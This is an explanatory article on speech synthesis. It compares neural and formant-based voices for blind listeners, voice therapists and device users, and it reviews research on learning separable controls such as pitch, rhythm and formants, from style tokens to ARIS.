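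Neural voices can now respond fast enough. *Compact Neural TTS Voices for Accessibility* (Jain, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple system with a delay of 13 milliseconds on a recent device. The system takes up 18 megabytes, and its speech scored 4.09 in a listening test in which human recordings scored 4.51. The paper reports no tests at high speaking rates or with blind listeners, so the system may still fall short for its intended users.

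Tests with sighted people can't settle the matter. In *Can Better Perception Become a Disadvantage?*, Melnik-Leroy and Navickas (2023) found that people blind from birth were better than sighted people at telling apart different qualities of synthetic speech. Their follow-up with a Lithuanian neural synthesizer, *Not All Listeners Are the Same* (2025), found that differences in F0 and F2 helped blind listeners but were useless or confusing to sighted ones. It used only one to three words at a time, so it provides no evidence about fast reading, but it does suggest that tuning a voice for sighted listeners could damage cues that blind listeners rely on.

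Blind users also disagree among themselves. In *From Mathieu Paquette, Product Manager at Humanware* (2025), a discussion on AppleVis, a site for blind users of Apple products, one user wrote that realistic voices had become responsive enough to use. The same user found Eloquence muffled and did not want to go back to it. In AppleVis's *General TTS Discussion Thread*, another user praised newer neural models as expressive yet responsive and wanted to use them with Apple's screen reader.

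The same person may want a natural-sounding voice for a novel and Eloquence for a spreadsheet. Everyone in the Google discussions said they listened to a book in a synthetic voice only if there was no audiobook. More natural voices are a clear gain for this kind of reading, and in November 2025 the National Federation of the Blind (2025) announced a partnership with ElevenLabs to offer the company's reading app to blind people across the United States.

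Eloquence is a 32-bit program that its owners no longer update, so it would be a problem even without neural synthesis. Proulx estimates that a modern replacement would cost at least several million dollars. Neural synthesis may have made that money harder to find, since most companies now have little reason to invest in formant voices.

### Voice therapists

Voice therapists treat hoarse or strained voices and help transgender people change how they sound. Listeners use both pitch (F0) and resonance (the formants) to judge whether a voice belongs to a man or a woman, so a therapist may want to work on the two separately.

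A formant synthesizer is well suited to demonstrating the difference between pitch and resonance. A therapist could play a vowel with F1 at 500 hertz and F2 at 1,500, then raise the pitch (F0) from 125 to 180 hertz without changing the formants. The therapist could then return F0 to 125 and raise both formants by 15%, to 575 and 1,725 hertz, which is roughly the effect of shortening the vocal tract from 17 centimetres to 14.8. The client would hear the effect of each change separately. If the therapist asks a neural system for a "brighter" voice, it may change pitch, resonance and breathiness together.

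Researchers have also used synthesizers to measure how breathy a patient's voice is. A listener adjusts the noise in a synthetic copy of the voice until the two match, then records the final setting in decibels. Another clinician can reproduce that value more easily than a rating such as "moderately breathy".

There is little evidence that therapists relied on formant synthesizers in everyday practice, so most probably missed out on a useful tool rather than lost one they were using. They work mainly with the client's own voice, and Praat can still measure its F0 and formants and shift them separately in a recording.

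### People who speak through a device

People who use a device to talk have probably gained the most. In the late 1980s and 1990s, many of them used DECtalk, a commercial synthesizer that grew out of Klatt's work. Women as well as men often chose Perfect Paul, a male voice, because it was the easiest to understand, so several people in a meeting might all speak with the same voice.

Synthesis from recordings made personal voices practical. By the 2000s, a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that often takes away speech, could record about an hour of speech (1,600 utterances) and receive a unit-selection voice. Many neural systems need only a short sample, which helps people who can no longer record for an hour. *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface* describes a system that turns brain signals from a person with ALS into isolated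 words, often in a close likeness of that person's voice.

These users need control over tone more than over formants. They may want to say "yes" warmly, doubtfully or with some irritation, before the conversation moves on. Researchers adjusted DECtalk's settings to make it sound sad or bored, but few people used the results. Editing an F0 curve takes too long in conversation. A button or a written instruction for "doubtful" would be more useful, if the system responded to it reliably.

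A more natural voice is not always welcome. The physicist Stephen Hawking kept a robotic voice based on Klatt's work long after better ones were available, because he had come to identify with it. The hardware that produced it was ageing, so engineers spent years recreating the voice in software before he died in 2018.

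## Can a network learn separate, meaningful controls without labels?

Someone who speaks through a device might want a setting that makes the voice sound doubtful. The labelled style controls of HMM synthesis could have provided one, but only after people had rated many recordings for how doubtful they sounded. From about 2018, researchers tried to get neural networks to learn such controls from recordings that nobody had rated.

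Networks trained without labels have had partial success. They learned settings that changed pitch, speed or background noise, but a person still had to listen to each setting to find out what it did, as with eigenvoices. Some settings also changed several properties together, and a theorem from 2018 explains why recordings alone can't prevent this. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2024, so newer systems may separate properties better, but the theorem still applies to them.

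*Deep Encoder-Decoder Models for Unsupervised Learning of Controllable Speech Synthesis* (Henter, Lorenzo-Trueba and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how much there is to control. CD-quality sound takes 705,600 bits per second, and the words account for perhaps 50 to 100 of them. Some of the rest is accidental, but much of it conveys the speaker's identity and mood, the emphasis, the room and the microphone. A network that receives only text has none of this information, so it produces something like an average.

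The usual remedy is a second input, a short list of numbers that the system computes from each recording during training. These numbers form a latent representation, which means that nobody specifies what each one stands for. Training makes them encode information that helps reproduce the recording but is missing from the text. Disentanglement means making each number represent only one property of the speech.

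### Style tokens

Wang, Stanton and colleagues (2018), in *Style Tokens*, added ten "global style tokens" to Tacotron. Each token is a list of 256 numbers that starts out random. (They have nothing to do with the audio tokens of a codec.) For every training recording, the system does the following:

1. A reference encoder compresses the recording's spectrogram into 128 numbers.
2. An attention network compares these numbers with the ten tokens and gives each token a positive weight. The weights add up to 1.
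3. The system adds up the weighted tokens, s = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + a₁₀g₁₀, and passes the result to Tacotron along with the text.
4. Tacotron predicts the spectrogram, and the training program adjusts the whole system, including the tokens, to reduce the error.

The researchers did not specify pitch or speed anywhere in this procedure. They trained the model on 147 hours of audiobooks read by one American narrator, then tried the tokens one at a time. One lowered the pitch, another made it fall over the course of the sentence, and a third made the speech faster. Multiplying the third token by a larger number made the speech even faster, and multiplying it by a negative number slowed it down, although no weight was negative during training.

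Some tokens changed more than one property of the speech. Wang and colleagues report that a token that lowers the pitch can also slow the speech down, because low pitch and slow speech often occurred together in the recordings.

As evidence that the controls were consistent, the paper plots pitch and loudness for two sentences, each spoken with three different tokens. The tokens differed from one another in the same way in both sentences, which is enough for a designer to label one of them low-pitched. Passing the test of accuracy would also require knowing how many hertz that token takes off the pitch, and passing the test of independence would require measuring what else it changes.

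Tokens separated speech from noise very well. The researchers added music, background noise and echo to part of a professional speaker's recordings. Ordinary Tacotron had a mean opinion score of 4.0 after training on clean speech, but only 1.35 when 95% of the recordings were noisy. The version with tokens stayed at about 4.0 because some tokens had absorbed the noise and others gave clean speech, though a person had to find a clean token by ear.

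### Sixteen numbers that should not be correlated

Hsu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Generative Modeling for Controllable Speech Synthesis*, tried to make the controls more independent with a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a recording into a few numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the recording from them. In the variational kind, the encoder gives a mean and a variance for each number, and the program draws the actual value at random. Training minimizes

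reconstruction error + D( q(z | recording) ‖ p(z) )

Here z is the list of numbers, q is the distribution the encoder gives for this recording, p is the prior, a distribution that describes all recordings together, and D measures how far q is from p. The second term penalizes information about a particular recording, because encoding more of it moves q further from p. Training therefore favors including only information that reduces the reconstruction error enough to outweigh the penalty.

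Hsu and colleagues used 16 numbers, with Tacotron 2 as the decoder. Their prior divides recordings into ten groups and treats the 16 numbers as uncorrelated within each group. They hoped each number would then capture a different property.

They trained one model on the same audiobooks as Wang and colleagues, changed one number at a time and measured the speech. Each value below is an average over 250 utterances. "Low" and "high" are three standard deviations either side of the middle:

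| Number changed | Measured property | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8, "pitch" | Average F0 | 178.3 Hz | 187.1 Hz | 204.4 Hz |
| | Duration | 3.5 s | 3.5 s | 3.5 s |
| No. 7, "speaking rate" | Average F0 | 197.1 Hz | 189.7 Hz | 182.5 Hz |
| | Duration | 3.0 s | 3.5 s | 4.0 s |

In this test, the two controls were only partly independent. The pitch control did not affect duration, but the speaking-rate control shifted F0 by about 15 hertz, more than half as much as the pitch control did. Hsu and colleagues point out that people also raise their pitch when they talk faster. The shift therefore probably makes the speech sound natural, but an experimenter studying speaking rate would have to correct the pitch separately.

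Accuracy is harder to judge because the control has no unit. A user could make a conversion table from measurements like these, but it would need many entries. Moving number 8 from the middle to the low setting lowers F0 by 9 hertz, while moving it equally far the other way raises F0 by 17. These figures are also averages, so the F0 of a particular sentence may differ.

Such a table would apply to only one trained model. In another model, which Hsu and colleagues trained on audiobooks read by more than a thousand people, the number that changed F0 was number 0. In a third model, four of the 16 numbers had no effect on the speech.

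With more numbers, the audiobook model copied prosody more accurately, but each number was harder to interpret. The researchers had the model copy the prosody of a recording and counted the frames with a wrong F0 or a wrong decision about whether the vocal folds were vibrating. The error rate was 51% with 16 numbers and 43% with 32.

The clearest success was again with noise. The researchers added noise to a random half of most speakers' recordings and to all the recordings of the other two. One number, the 13th, separated noisy from clean speech far better than any other. When set to produce clean speech, the model scored 4.25 for naturalness on the two speakers with no clean recordings, compared with 3.32 for a model with style tokens and 2.87 for ordinary Tacotron 2. But the researchers had added the noise independently of the words and, for most speakers, of the voice, and properties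 of natural speech rarely vary so independently.

### Seven emotions without emotion labels

Henter and colleagues tested whether networks could discover emotions. A Japanese voice actress had recorded 8,400 utterances in seven styles: neutral, happy, sad, calm, insecure, excited and angry. The networks that produced the sound received the text but not the emotion.

One of their methods works somewhat like a codec, but represents a whole sentence by a single codebook entry of eight numbers. The codebook had 1,344 entries, but the two versions of the system used only 61 and 29 on the 1,680 test sentences. Nearly every entry had its own single emotion. A person who knew the usual emotion for each entry could have correctly named a test sentence's emotion from its entry 96% of the time with one version and 98% with the other.

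Fifty listeners then rated the speech. Its quality ratings did not differ significantly from those of a system trained with emotion labels, and the listeners recognized its emotions at least as well.

The recordings made this task unusually easy. The actress was told to keep each emotion constant, so emotion was almost the only thing in the speech that couldn't be predicted from the text. The program that set the duration of each sound did use emotion labels. The researchers also needed labels afterwards to find the sad setting, which they calculated by averaging the numbers for all the sad training sentences. Henter and colleagues say that methods of this kind give no indication beforehand of what a control will change.

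The experiment shows that a network can find groups when one property dominates. Learning separate controls for pitch and speed is a different problem, because both vary continuously and in the same recordings.

### Why recordings alone cannot pick the right controls

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that there is no general way for a network to learn separate, meaningful controls without labels.

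Suppose that recordings differ only in pitch and speaking rate, that the two are independent, and that each follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Let z₁ be the pitch and z₂ the rate, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The probability density of a recording is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp( −(z₁² + z₂²)/2 )

This depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the average recording. On a graph with pitch along one axis and rate along the other, points with equal density therefore form circles. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

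u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², the new pair has the same density as the old one, and u₁ and u₂ are also independent. A decoder that converts u back to z before making the sound will produce the same recordings with the same probabilities, so we can't tell from the recordings which pair is the right one.

A user would notice the difference immediately. Say the average is 190 hertz and 4 syllables per second, and one standard deviation is 20 hertz for pitch and half a syllable per second for rate:

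| Control raised by 1 | F0 | Syllables per second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 190 Hz | 4.0 |
| z₁ | 210 Hz | 4.0 |
| z₂ | 190 Hz | 4.5 |
| u₁ | 204 Hz | 4.35 |
| u₂ | 176 Hz | 4.35 |

Both of the u controls fail the test of independence, although the speech is just as good.

The theorem extends this to two or more independent properties, as long as their distribution has a density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations then leave the distribution unchanged while making every new number depend on every old one. A rotation alone does this only for Gaussian variables with equal spread. For other distributions, one can convert each property to a Gaussian variable with the same spread, rotate, and then reverse the conversion.

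The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is that the properties are independent, which pitch and speaking rate are not. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent properties. Dependence also adds another problem, because two uncorrelated numbers cannot exactly match pitch and rate if those are correlated in the recordings. One number could instead represent speaking rate along with its usual effect on pitch, and the other could represent the remaining pitch variation. Raising the first would then change both properties, and raising the second would change only pitch. Hsu and colleagues measured this pattern, though it may have other causes.

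The second assumption is that the method sees nothing except unlabelled recordings and has to work whatever process produced them.

### What can break the tie

Real recordings have structure. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that the theorem ignores such structure in real data, and that some models may naturally learn the intended controls. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do so reliably.

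Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to find out. They used six kinds of variational autoencoder, six strengths of penalty, 50 random starting points and seven sets of images, mostly of simple shapes and objects. They also compared six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the mutual information gap, is for a single property

gap = (I₁ − I₂)/H

where I₁ is how much the most informative latent number reveals about the property, I₂ is the same for the second most informative, and H is the total uncertainty about the property. In the pitch example, z₂ reveals nothing about pitch, so the gap is as large as it can be. For u₁ and u₂ it is zero, because both reveal the same amount.

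The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. The study also found no reliable way to recognize a good model without labels. Settings that had worked on one set of images did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59% of the time. All six measures need the true values of the properties, or something equivalent, so anyone who can calculate them already has labels. The difficulty of choosing a model applies to speech too, though the exact percentages may not.

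Locatello and colleagues suggest several sources of help, including a small amount of labelling, knowing which examples share a property, and the order of events in time. Speech data already provides some of this. A transcript supplies the words, and the speaker usually stays the same throughout a recording while the speech sounds change many times a second. Wang's and Hsu's teams used both facts by giving their models the text and allowing only one set of style numbers for each sentence.

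This helps to separate style from words, but doesn't guarantee it. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier design without tokens, in which the reference encoder's 128 numbers went straight into Tacotron. When the reference recording was a 10-character phrase and the new text had 258 characters, the system compressed the new text toward the length of the old phrase. This happened because the numbers encoded the phrase's timing along with its style, and it did not happen when the system used tokens.

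Neither the transcript nor the one-set-per-sentence rule can separate two properties that both last for a whole sentence, such as a low voice and a slow delivery. The models relied on details of their design to separate these. For example, style tokens must have positive weights, which rules out a simple rotation but still allows a positive mixture of "low" and "slow".

### Separating speech with narrow channels

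SpeechSplit gets more help from its design. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck*, built it to change properties of a recording rather than to read text aloud. It divides speech into content, rhythm, pitch and timbre (the character of a person's voice). Three encoders handle the first three:

| Encoder | What it receives | Width of its last layer |
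|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | The full spectrogram | 1 |
| Content | The spectrogram, with sections randomly stretched or squeezed in time | 8 |
| Pitch | The F0 curve, adjusted to the same average and spread for every speaker, also randomly stretched or squeezed | 32 |

The decoder receives the output of all three encoders and a speaker label, and has to reconstruct the original spectrogram. Only the rhythm encoder receives the original timing, so it has to pass the timing on, and its channel is so narrow that little else fits. The pitch encoder never receives the speech sounds, so the content encoder has to supply them. The speaker label supplies the timbre. If every channel is just wide enough, each encoder can carry only the property that the others can't supply.

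Qian and colleagues proved that this works if the properties are independent and each channel has exactly the right capacity, but they acknowledge that these conditions may not hold in practice. When they made the rhythm channel too wide, it carried everything, so changing the rhythm also changed the pitch and timbre, and the controls for those two did nothing. To find suitable widths, they blanked one input at a time and checked that the corresponding property disappeared from the output, which still required a person who knew what should disappear.

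To change one property, a user takes it from another recording. In one example, a woman said "Please call Stella" with falling pitch on the name, and a man said it with rising pitch. When the system took only the pitch from the man's recording, the pitch of the woman's "Stella" rose, while her timing and formants changed little. Rhythm transfer also worked to some extent between different sentences. When the system applied the rhythm of "And we will go meet her Wednesday", the word "please" stretched to cover the time of "and we will".

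For a listening test, the researchers chose 20 pairs of recordings that clearly differed in the property under test. Listeners heard both recordings and a converted version, and chose the recording that the converted version resembled more in pitch, rhythm or timbre. They mostly chose the target recording for properties that the system had changed and the source recording for the others. This is good evidence of separation, but a choice between two very different recordings won't reveal whether changing one property slightly alters another. A voice whose formants had shifted by 5% would still sound more like its source than like a different person.

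After a pitch-only change, about 9% of frames had a wrong F0 or a wrong voicing decision. The speech quality score fell with each additional change, from 4.65 for the original recordings to 3.79 for pitch-only changes and 2.79 for changes to all three properties.

"Unsupervised" in the paper's title means that the system needs no transcripts, but it still needs speaker labels and a program that extracts F0. That program has a human definition of pitch built in, so the network didn't have to learn one.

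### A codec that separates speech with labels

An ordinary audio codec mixes the properties of speech in its tokens. *NaturalSpeech 3* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a codec with separate sets of codes for content, prosody and acoustic detail, each updated every 12.5 milliseconds. One more list of numbers describes the timbre of the whole recording.

Ju and colleagues point out that separate sets of codes do not by themselves separate the properties, so they gave each set a narrow channel of eight numbers and added labels. The prosody codes must predict F0, the content codes the phonetic symbols, and the timbre numbers the speaker's identity.

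They also used gradient reversal, a technique for removing unwanted information. A second network tries to predict F0 from the content codes, and the training program adjusts the encoder so that this network fails. For F0 alone, the encoder's training minimizes roughly

reconstruction error + E(F0 from prosody codes) − λ · E(F0 from content codes)

where E is the prediction error and λ sets how much the last term counts. The minus sign rewards the encoder for making F0 hard to read from the content codes. Other networks do the same for phonetic symbols in the prosody codes and for both properties in the detail codes.

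Ju and colleagues found that content and prosody tended to end up in the detail codes, because these had no labels of their own. They therefore removed the detail codes at random during training, so that the other codes had to be enough to produce recognizable, if poorer, speech.

The complete text-to-speech system, trained on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, came very close to human recordings in side-by-side comparisons. When Ju and colleagues replaced it with a version without separate codes, the word error rate rose from 1.8% to 2.5% and listeners liked the speech less. Separation therefore doesn't have to reduce quality, although it did in SpeechSplit. It may not explain all of the improvement, though, because the version without it also used a codec that reproduced recordings less accurately.

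Users control this system by example too. They can supply one recording for the voice, another for the prosody and a third for the speed, which is more flexible than copying everything from one sample. But to get an F0 of exactly 200 hertz, they have to find or make a recording that has it.

The four main systems differ a good deal in how much they were told:

| | Words or phonetic symbols | Speaker labels | Measured F0 |
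|---|---|---|---|
| Style tokens | Yes | No | No |
| Hsu and colleagues' audiobook model | Yes | Not needed, one speaker | No |
| SpeechSplit | No | Yes | Yes |
| NaturalSpeech 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two systems that received measured F0 have a dedicated place for pitch by design. In the other two, the design did not determine where the pitch control would be, and people found it by listening.

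### Checking what leaked

A common check for leakage is to train a classifier to read a property from numbers that should not contain it. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1,024 style tokens on 68 hours of TED talks, without speaker labels. A simple classifier then used the style numbers to identify the speaker, out of 431, 75% of the time. Guessing would have been right about 0.2% of the time, and a standard speaker-recognition method was right 73% of the time.

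The designers did not count this as a failure, because the model had nowhere else to store the speaker's identity. They even suggest using it to choose a voice. But "style" in this model therefore includes who is speaking, so a user who wanted to borrow only a speaker's lively delivery would probably get the voice as well. Hsu and colleagues similarly identified speakers with 95% accuracy from the latent numbers of a model that had no speaker labels, but those numbers were supposed to represent differences between speakers. The same result would have been a serious fault in SpeechSplit's content codes.

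A classifier that fails is less informative than one that succeeds, because gradient reversal trains the encoder against only one network, and a different network trained afterwards may still be able to read the information. A successful classifier doesn't prove crosstalk either, since it may read a property from a number that doesn't control that property. Changing one number and measuring the speech, as Hsu and colleagues did for pitch and duration, is a more direct test.

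Phoneticians would not regain their F2 setting even if a network perfectly separated content, pitch, rhythm and timbre. A vowel's F2 depends on both the vowel and the speaker, so SpeechSplit and NaturalSpeech 3 spread it across content and timbre. A researcher who wants a vowel a third of the way from the one in "boot" to the one in "beet" has no single code to change.

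## Can formants be built back into a neural synthesizer?

Several research groups have built formants back into neural synthesizers, though mostly into systems that edit recordings and can't turn text into speech. They specified controls such as F2 in advance instead of waiting for a network to learn them. They have done this in two ways.

In some systems, a network receives formant values as input and learns from recordings to produce speech with those formants. If a user then raises F2 by 200 hertz, the learned weights determine how the sound changes. In other systems, the network only estimates settings for a signal processor much like Klatt's, which uses fixed formulas to turn them into sound. The same edit then moves the resonance by 200 hertz regardless of what the network has learned. This difference matters most when a user wants a sound that is rare in the recordings, because a network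 may respond poorly to formant values outside its training data.

### Pitch came first

Researchers solved the easier problem of pitch first. Wang, Takaki and Yamagishi (2019), in *Neural source-filter waveform models for statistical parametric speech synthesis*, describe vocoders that begin with a sine wave at the requested F0:

e(t) = 0.1 · sin( 2π · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₜ) / 16,000 )

Here fₜ is the F0 at sample t. There are 16,000 samples per second, so at a steady 200 hertz the wave completes a cycle every 80 samples. The program adds seven overtones and a little noise, and it uses noise alone where the vocal folds don't vibrate. A network then reshapes this signal into speech in five stages. The researchers looked at the signal after each stage and found that the formants appeared gradually while F0 stayed the same.

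The best version sounded about as good as WaveNet and ran at least 100 times as fast. When the model started from noise instead of a sine wave, the speech was intelligible but its pitch was unstable.

They also tested whether the speech followed the F0 curve that a user supplied. Both vocoders also received a mel spectrogram, which contains an F0 of its own, and the researchers made the two disagree slightly. They then calculated how closely the F0 of the finished speech correlated with each:

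| | Neural source-filter model | WaveNet |
|---|---|---|
| With the supplied F0 curve | 0.986–0.992 | 0.917–0.920 |
| With the F0 in the spectrogram | 0.900–0.907 | 0.971–0.975 |

WaveNet's pitch followed the spectrogram, so editing the F0 curve would have had little effect. The spectrogram and F0 curve had agreed throughout training, so WaveNet could learn pitch from either. The differences in the table look small because the curves were so similar that even mismatched ones correlated at about 0.9. The test didn't include large changes in pitch. A correlation also wouldn't reveal a constant error of 5 hertz, but a model that starts from a sine wave at the right frequency is unlikely to make that error.

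The formants still arise inside the network, however, so these vocoders restore an F0 setting but not an F2 setting.

### Training a network through a signal processor

The other main ingredient is differentiable digital signal processing. *A Review of Differentiable Digital Signal Processing for Music & Speech Synthesis* (2023) uses the term for signal-processing operations written in software that can differentiate them automatically.

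This makes it possible to train a network through a resonator. Networks learn by small corrections, so for every number a network produces, the training program has to calculate whether a slightly higher value would have reduced the error. Suppose a network estimates an F2 of 1,400 hertz for a vowel whose real F2 is 1,450. The synthesized spectrum has too much energy just below the real peak and too little just above it. From this mismatch, the program calculates that F2 should be higher and adjusts the network's weights to raise it, so nobody has to supply the correct F2.

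The method can fail when an estimate is far off. In *Self-Supervised Source-Filter Model of Speech Production*, Meka, Ramesh and Kodukula (2026) explain that comparing spectra gives little guidance about F0 once the predicted harmonics are far from the real ones. Their system therefore has a separate F0 target, calculated from how regularly the waveform repeats.

An influential early system for music used a neural network to control a signal processor. As *MIDI-DDSP* (2021) describes it, the network sets 127 numbers per frame: F0, the overall level, the relative strengths of 60 harmonics and the levels of 65 noise bands. Each number has a clear meaning, but a formant appears only as a group of strong harmonics. To raise F2, a user would have to rebalance many of the 60 harmonics, much as they would have to adjust many bands of a mel spectrogram. They could set F2 directly only if the signal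 processor's designer had included a control for it.

### Networks that learn to follow formant values

Wavebender GAN, a 2022 system by Beck and colleagues, lets a user set formants without a formant resonator. For each frame, the user supplies F0, F1, F2, the spectral centroid and spectral slope (two measures of how energy is spread across the spectrum), and a flag for whether the vocal folds are vibrating. One network turns these values into a mel spectrogram, a second sharpens it, and HiFi-GAN, a neural vocoder, converts it to sound. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to produce output that another can't tell from real data.

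The researchers trained the system on about 24 hours of audiobooks read by one American woman. Twenty-nine listeners gave its copies of ten recordings a mean opinion score of 4.12, compared with 4.44 for copies made by HiFi-GAN from the full spectrogram. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped. The few values a user supplies, and what the networks had learned about this voice, were therefore enough to produce natural-sounding speech.

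Control was less successful. Pitch edits were inaccurate at first, probably because the recordings contained few very high or very low pitches. Beck and colleagues largely solved this by adding pitch-shifted copies of the recordings to the training data. Making formant-shifted copies would have required a good way to edit formants, which they were still trying to build. They did not add any such copies, and they blame this for the system's weaker control of F1 and F2.

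When a user changed F1, another network also predicted a new F2 to go with it, because the two vary together in real speech. On the system's demonstration page, *An architecture for phonetically meaningful speech manipulation*, lowering F1 by 30% turns "forms" into "fools", and raising it by 30% produces "frogs". Since F2 could change too, an experimenter couldn't attribute the new word to F1 alone.

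The other two controls had unexpected effects. Raising the spectral centroid by 30% produced a lisp, with "sh" sounding like "th", and changing the slope mainly changed the loudness. Both quantities have exact mathematical definitions, but a user would not guess from their names how they affect speech.

Wavebender GAN also worked for only one voice. Pérez Zarazaga and colleagues trained their similar system on VCTK, a set of recordings of 110 English speakers with various accents, and it could copy the voices of speakers held out for testing. It was as accurate as Praat for F0 edits and generally more accurate for formants. Crosstalk was mixed, with larger errors in the unedited properties than Praat after changes to F0 or F1, but smaller errors after changes to F2.

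*HiFi-Glot* partly returns to Klatt's design. Its first network turns the user's values into the coefficients of an all-pole filter, which consists entirely of resonances. The network also outputs 128 numbers with no assigned meaning. A neural source-filter model uses those numbers and F0 to produce a source signal, which the filter then shapes.

The filter has up to 25 resonances, and a person can calculate the frequency of each, but none is designated as F2. The first network has to learn which filter coefficients correspond to an F2 of, say, 1,450 hertz. The source signal may also contain some formant structure.

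The developers trained the system on 1,664 hours of speech. To test it, they scaled one setting at a time by factors from 0.7 to 1.3 and measured the result. The system was more accurate than Praat for F0 and all three formants on most settings. Its advantage over the earlier neural system was clearest when lowering formants.

In a listening test, 20 native English speakers rated speech in which F1, F2 and F3 were scaled together, as they would be for a longer or shorter vocal tract. Praat scored highest at a scaling factor of 1.0, which leaves the formants unchanged, because it reuses the source signal from the recording. Its scores fell quickly as the edits got larger, and HiFi-Glot scored higher than Praat at every other factor.

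### ARIS: a formula for every control

Ding and Xu (2026) argue in *ARIS* that the learned link between control and sound is a potential bottleneck, because it holds only where the training data cover the range of settings. Few phoneticians have 1,664 hours of speech, particularly of a dialect or a language with few recordings. ARIS needs an hour or less from one speaker. Its network only has to learn to analyse speech, because the part that makes the sound needs no training.

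To edit a recording, ARIS does the following:

1. A separate program finds F0 and marks the frames in which the vocal folds vibrate.
2. The network estimates the other settings every 10 milliseconds. These include the frequencies and bandwidths of F1, F2 and F3, the shape of the vocal-fold pulse and the spectrum of the noise.
3. The user changes a setting for the whole recording or part of it, either in hertz or as a ratio.
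4. The signal processor takes a pulse shape from a table, repeats it at F0 and adds the noise.
5. It passes this source through a filter that represents the vocal tract.

The filter is

H(z) = D₁(z)·D₂(z) / [ A₁(z)·A₂(z)·A₃(z) · R₁(z)·R₂(z)· … ·R₈(z) ]

where A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the sections for F1, F2 and F3. The eight R sections are further resonators, which account for the rest of the spectrum. D₁ and D₂ produce the dips that occur in nasal sounds, and the system can switch them off. The z is standard notation for a filter that works sample by sample. Apart from a gain constant, each formant section is Klatt's 1980 resonator.

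Suppose a user raises F2 from 1,450 to 1,700 hertz, with a bandwidth of 100 hertz and 16,000 samples per second. In Klatt's formula, the F2 resonator's coefficient B falls from 1.652 to 1.540. The other 21 coefficients across the 11 resonators stay the same.

To train the network, the program minimizes

spectral error + 2 × formant error + periodicity error

The spectral error compares the synthesized speech with the recording, and the periodicity error compares how regular the two are in different frequency bands. The formant error, which Ding and Xu call the formant loss, is the difference between the network's estimates of the formants and bandwidths and Praat's measurements of them in the same recording. Training takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card.

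### How well ARIS follows its settings

Ding and Xu trained separate models on five sets of recordings in Mandarin, English and Dutch. They compared ARIS with three other systems:

- KlattGrid, Praat's version of Klatt's synthesizer;
- HiFi-Glot, after further training on the same hour of speech as ARIS;
- WORLD, a signal-processing vocoder that can change F0 but describes the vocal tract by a smooth curve without separate formants.

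For the control test, they scaled each formant in 60 sentences by factors from 0.7 to 1.3. If the F2 of a system's unedited copy was 1,500 hertz at some point, the target for a factor of 1.2 was 1,800 hertz. They then measured the edited speech with Praat, leaving out the worst 5% of frames to reduce the effect of formant-tracking errors.

The table gives the median errors for Mandarin sentences, along with the average MUSHRA scores for unedited copies in both languages:

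| | F1 error | F2 error | F3 error | MUSHRA, Mandarin | MUSHRA, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIS | 35.9 Hz | 37.8 Hz | 110.1 Hz | 87.5 | 62.2 |
| KlattGrid | 41.3 Hz | 72.3 Hz | 346.9 Hz | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| HiFi-Glot | 47.0 Hz | 142.8 Hz | 356.4 Hz | 83.0 | 70.5 |
| WORLD | no setting | no setting | no setting | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Human recording | – | – | – | 97.5 | 96.8 |

The F2 column matters most for many vowel experiments. In a series from "boot" to "beet" in which F2 rises by 100 hertz at each step, errors of 38 hertz would make the steps slightly uneven, but errors of 143 hertz could put neighbouring syllables in the wrong order.

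ARIS also had very little crosstalk between formants. When Ding and Xu changed one formant by up to 20%, the others moved by 0.04% at most. Changing F0 moved the measured F1 by 1.7%, and changing the pulse shape moved it by 1.6%. Some of that may be measurement error, since both edits alter the low harmonics from which Praat estimates F1.

They did not report crosstalk with loudness. Moving F1 also changes the strength of the higher formants, as in Klatt's cascade branch, so an experimenter who wants equally loud syllables would need to check their loudness.

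ARIS was less accurate when raising F1 by more than 10%, producing smaller increases than requested. Lowering F1 by 30% clearly reduced the predicted naturalness of the speech.

### The same sound with the wrong labels

Ding and Xu also trained ARIS without the formant loss. The system still had a resonator labelled F2, and its copies of Mandarin sentences sounded as good as before:

| | Full system | Without the formant loss |
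|---|---|---|
| Spectral distance from the recording | 7.47 | 7.44 |
| Predicted naturalness (1 to 5) | 3.04 | 3.14 |
| F2 error | 37.8 Hz | 359.6 Hz |
| F3 error | 110.1 Hz | 658.7 Hz |
| Average crosstalk | 0.02% | 0.80% |

The version without the formant loss was slightly better on the first two measures, and both differences were statistically significant. A developer who checked only the quality of the copies would have chosen this version, even though its F2 setting no longer controlled F2.

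The filter equation shows how this can happen. Its lower line is a product of 11 resonators, and swapping the factors doesn't change the result. Suppose one of the eight extra resonators produces a vowel's second formant, at 1,450 hertz. The resonator labelled F2 can then sit at another frequency, with a bandwidth so wide that it only tilts the spectrum a little. The vowel sounds right, but a user who raises "F2" will change something other than the second formant. This is an example of the ambiguity in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, since the recordings alone don't determine which number should represent which property.

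The result separates two of the five tests, coverage and meaning. Both versions did well on coverage, which copy synthesis measures. Meaning depends on whether the resonator labelled F2 produces the second formant. In this design the formant loss keeps it doing so, because putting a physically meaningful quantity into the formulas was not enough.

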